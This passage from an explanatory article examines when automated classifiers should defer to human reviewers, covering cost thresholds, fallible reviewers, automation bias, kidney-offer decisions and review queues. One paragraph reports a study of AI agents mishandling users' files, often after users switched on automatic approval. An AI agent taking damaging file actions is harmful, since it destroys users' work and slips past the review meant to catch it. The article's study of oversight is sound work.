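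Muric and Minton also applied the method to a real system that decides whether two records describe the same thing. It appeared to reach an F1 above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs. But the pairs were unlabelled, so they calculated the result from the classifier's own scores, assuming these were well calibrated. An overconfident classifier would look just as good. They also assume that reviewers are never wrong.

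Muric and Minton note that if every error is equally bad, reviewers should see the cases closest to 50%. When some errors are worse than others, a review is worth most at the threshold the operator would use without reviewers. For the payment company, that threshold is 18%, and each review there saves about 108. If the company sent reviewers the accounts closest to 50% instead, they would be reviewing accounts it should suspend immediately.

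*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) deals with reviewers who make mistakes. Their classifier uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. They count an expert review as a loss of 1, a false alarm as 3 and a missed warm day as 100. Their formula for the loss from review is the same as the one above, except that a review causes no delay.

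| Policy | Cost per day | Days reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, with a threshold based on the costs | 0.596 | none |
| Their own method, perfect reviewer | 0.567 | 44% |
| A simple confidence rule, perfect reviewer | 0.416 | 31% |
| Their own method, reviewer right 70% of the time | 1.563 | 37% |

Even a perfect reviewer reduced the cost by only about 5% under the more elaborate method, and by 30% under the simple rule. Using a reviewer who was right 70% of the time gave far worse results than a well-chosen automatic threshold, even though the system accounted for his error rate and sent him fewer cases. An operator should therefore compare human review with the best automatic threshold it could use, rather than its current one.

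Yu and colleagues also show that review raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases sent for review. With their method, the reviewer had to be about 93% accurate. A less accurate reviewer can still reduce losses when one kind of error is much worse than the other. In the payment example, a reviewer who is right 60% of the time is just accurate enough to do this for a few accounts. The study's simulated reviewers made mistakes at random, but real reviewers probably make more mistakes on hard cases, which are the ones a system sends them.

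### Kidneys that cannot wait

In the United States, nearly 30% of kidneys recovered from deceased donors are never transplanted. Hospitals receive offers in a fixed order of priority, and each kidney deteriorates while they decide. The organisation handling the kidney can place it faster by skipping the order, but that is unfair to the patients at the top of the list. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a system to recommend which kidneys to offer out of order.

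In one study of a system for kidney offers, wrongly skipping the order of offers counted as half as bad as wrongly keeping to it. The system should therefore recommend skipping the order when the probability that someone accepts the kidney within the first 100 offers is below two-thirds. Two simple models each calculate a 99% confidence interval for this probability, and each makes a recommendation only if its whole interval lies on one side of two-thirds. If neither model makes a recommendation, or if their recommendations conflict, the system defers.

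| | Share of 21,574 test kidneys | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both models sure and in agreement | 79.4% | 85% |
| Only one model sure | 14.2% | 57% to 61% |
| Deferred | 6.5% | 70% |

The system therefore resolved 93.5% of cases. A more complex model decided the deferred cases in the study, so the 70% doesn't measure how well people would do.

The middle row points to a possible problem with how systems choose cases for review. The kidneys on which only one model was confident were harder than the ones the system deferred. A narrow confidence interval means that the model had enough data on similar kidneys to estimate their acceptance rate well. If that rate is 60%, the system can conclude with high confidence that it is below two-thirds and recommend skipping the order, although someone would have accepted six in ten of those kidneys within the first 100 offers. Sending these cases to a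 person would help only if the person had information the model lacked. Pollack and colleagues suspect that much of the uncertainty here is unavoidable, in which case a review would use up time while the kidney deteriorates.

They also suggest having people review the rules in advance. The system's recommendations come from 113 readable rules, such as one about kidneys within a particular range of quality scores and creatinine levels. A doctor could check all 113 before any kidney arrives, which would take far less work than checking 21,574 kidneys and would delay none of them.

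In a trial, an AI agent compared the rules with medical research. It recommended keeping 62 rules, sending cases covered by another 43 to doctors, and considering the opposite action for the other eight. Six of those eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury, and the agent questioned them because recent studies suggest that such kidneys often do well. About 81% of the test kidneys would still have qualified for an automatic recommendation. No doctor has confirmed the agent's judgements, but the trial shows how a person could question past practice as well as individual decisions. A reviewer who sees one kidney at a time would be unlikely to notice that a whole group is being rejected for an outdated reason.

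### Reviewers who agree with the machine

In the formula, *a* should be the reviewer's accuracy after seeing the machine's verdict, which may be lower than the same person's accuracy working alone. People tend to rely too much on automated advice, a habit called automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and checked their instruments less when the automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

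In the extreme case, a reviewer approves every suspension the system proposes, so he catches all of the fraud but none of the mistakes. The company gets the same decisions as it would from an automatic system, but it gets them later and pays for a review. For an account with a 30% probability of fraud, the expected loss with this reviewer is 235, compared with 170 for suspending the account immediately.

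Partial inattention is more realistic and nearly as bad. Suppose reviewers examine half of the cases properly and approve action on the rest without looking. They then make the right decision for 97.5% of fraudsters but only 47.5% of honest customers. Review is now the best option only when the probability of fraud is between about 14% and 29%. For accounts with a 10% probability of fraud, the expected loss from review rises from 48 to 131, so the company would do better to leave those accounts alone. The company might miss this problem in its own statistics, which would show reviewers catching nearly all of the fraud.

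Evidence on how readily people defer to algorithms is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another laboratory study, people with advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Several studies of real decisions found that people often overrode the algorithm's recommendations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, so an operator has to measure it in its own team. It can do this, for example, by mixing cases with known answers into the queue, including some where the machine's suggestion is wrong.

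Frequent approval requests seem to make people less careful. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who use AI agents described becoming less cautious over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the user was approving. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often review prevents damage.

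Experience may change how people supervise, not just make them careless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. A person who watches the work and steps in when something looks wrong may be more useful than one who approves every step.

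To make a review more than a formality, the operator can ask for the reviewer's own judgement before showing the machine's, show a range instead of a single number, and require a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. It can also check a sample of the cases on which the reviewer and the machine agreed. These steps make each review slower or more expensive. In the payment example, raising review accuracy from 80% to 95% would be worth it for an account with a 10% probability of fraud even if the cost of a review rose from 5 to about 42.

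Reviewers also get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) trained a system to account for the drop in reviewers' accuracy as their workload builds up. It performed better than methods that assume constant accuracy, although it was tested on simulated reviewers.

### When cases arrive faster than people can review them

Suppose the payment company's staff can review 100 accounts a day and the system sends them 110. The backlog grows by 10 a day, so after two months 600 accounts are waiting and each review comes six days late. If suspension after six days prevents only 10% of the harm, reviewing an account with a 10% probability of fraud has an expected loss of about 105, compared with 100 for ignoring it. Sending staff 10% too many cases has therefore made such accounts not worth reviewing at all, even though staff could have reviewed 100 a day on time.

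The company should instead stop sending reviewers the cases on which a review saves least. Suppose 500 accounts each have a 25% probability of fraud, 2,000 each have a 5% probability, and staff can review only 500. A review saves about 79 on each higher-risk account and 19 on each of the others, so staff should review the higher-risk accounts. The system should leave the other 2,000 alone, since suspending them would be much worse.

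A busy queue has the same effect on the thresholds as a higher *k*, because each new case delays all the others. If that delay costs 50, a review costs 55 instead of 5 and is the best choice only between 10% and 32%. The company should then automatically dismiss more cases and suspend more accounts than it would on a quiet day.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove a version of this for a system that sends its riskiest cases to people. The longer the queue for human review, the riskier a new case should be before the system adds it. When the classifier becomes less reliable, the system should usually send people more cases, even though the queue grows. These two rules conflict when many unfamiliar cases arrive at once, which both makes the classifier less reliable and fills the queue.

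One simulation modelled a moderation service that received ten posts a minute and had five reviewers, each able to check 1.2 a minute. Total loss, in arbitrary units, averaged 58 with a fixed threshold, 27 with one that adjusted to the queue, and 26 with one that also adjusted to the classifier's reliability. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came from adjusting to the queue. However, the fixed threshold was a weak baseline. On average it left the five reviewers with less than one post between them, so they had almost nothing to do, and a lower fixed threshold would probably have done better.

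No threshold can make up for too few reviewers. Wang and Rachev show that if cases that require human review arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, either the queue grows without end or the operator breaks its own safety standard. To avoid both, the operator has to hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases.

If the operator doesn't choose which cases go unreviewed, the reviewers may choose for themselves. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check drafts written by AI. When risky drafts become more common, the queue grows and each minute of checking delays more work, so reviewers let more medium-risk drafts through unread just when checking matters most. The result is theoretical, but many workplaces have the conditions for it, since busy periods such as the end of a quarter often bring harder cases too.

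A full queue also leaves the operator with less information. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, 2026) study a system that learns whether its answers were right only when an expert reviews them. If a few lucky early results make the system too confident about one type of case, it stops sending that type to experts and gets no feedback to correct the error. They solve this by assuming the worst about any type of case with few reviews. The system then sends more of those cases to experts at first and fewer as evidence accumulates, while allowing for the length of the queue.

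In tests on mathematics and medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made a large difference when experts were slow and none when they could answer each question before the next one arrived. Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right. An operator whose reviewers make mistakes, and who has no such algorithm, can get much of the same benefit by reserving a small part of its review capacity for randomly chosen cases that the system has already dismissed or acted on. In Canale's simulation, staff could have learned that the model was closing real attacks only by checking a sample of the closed alerts.
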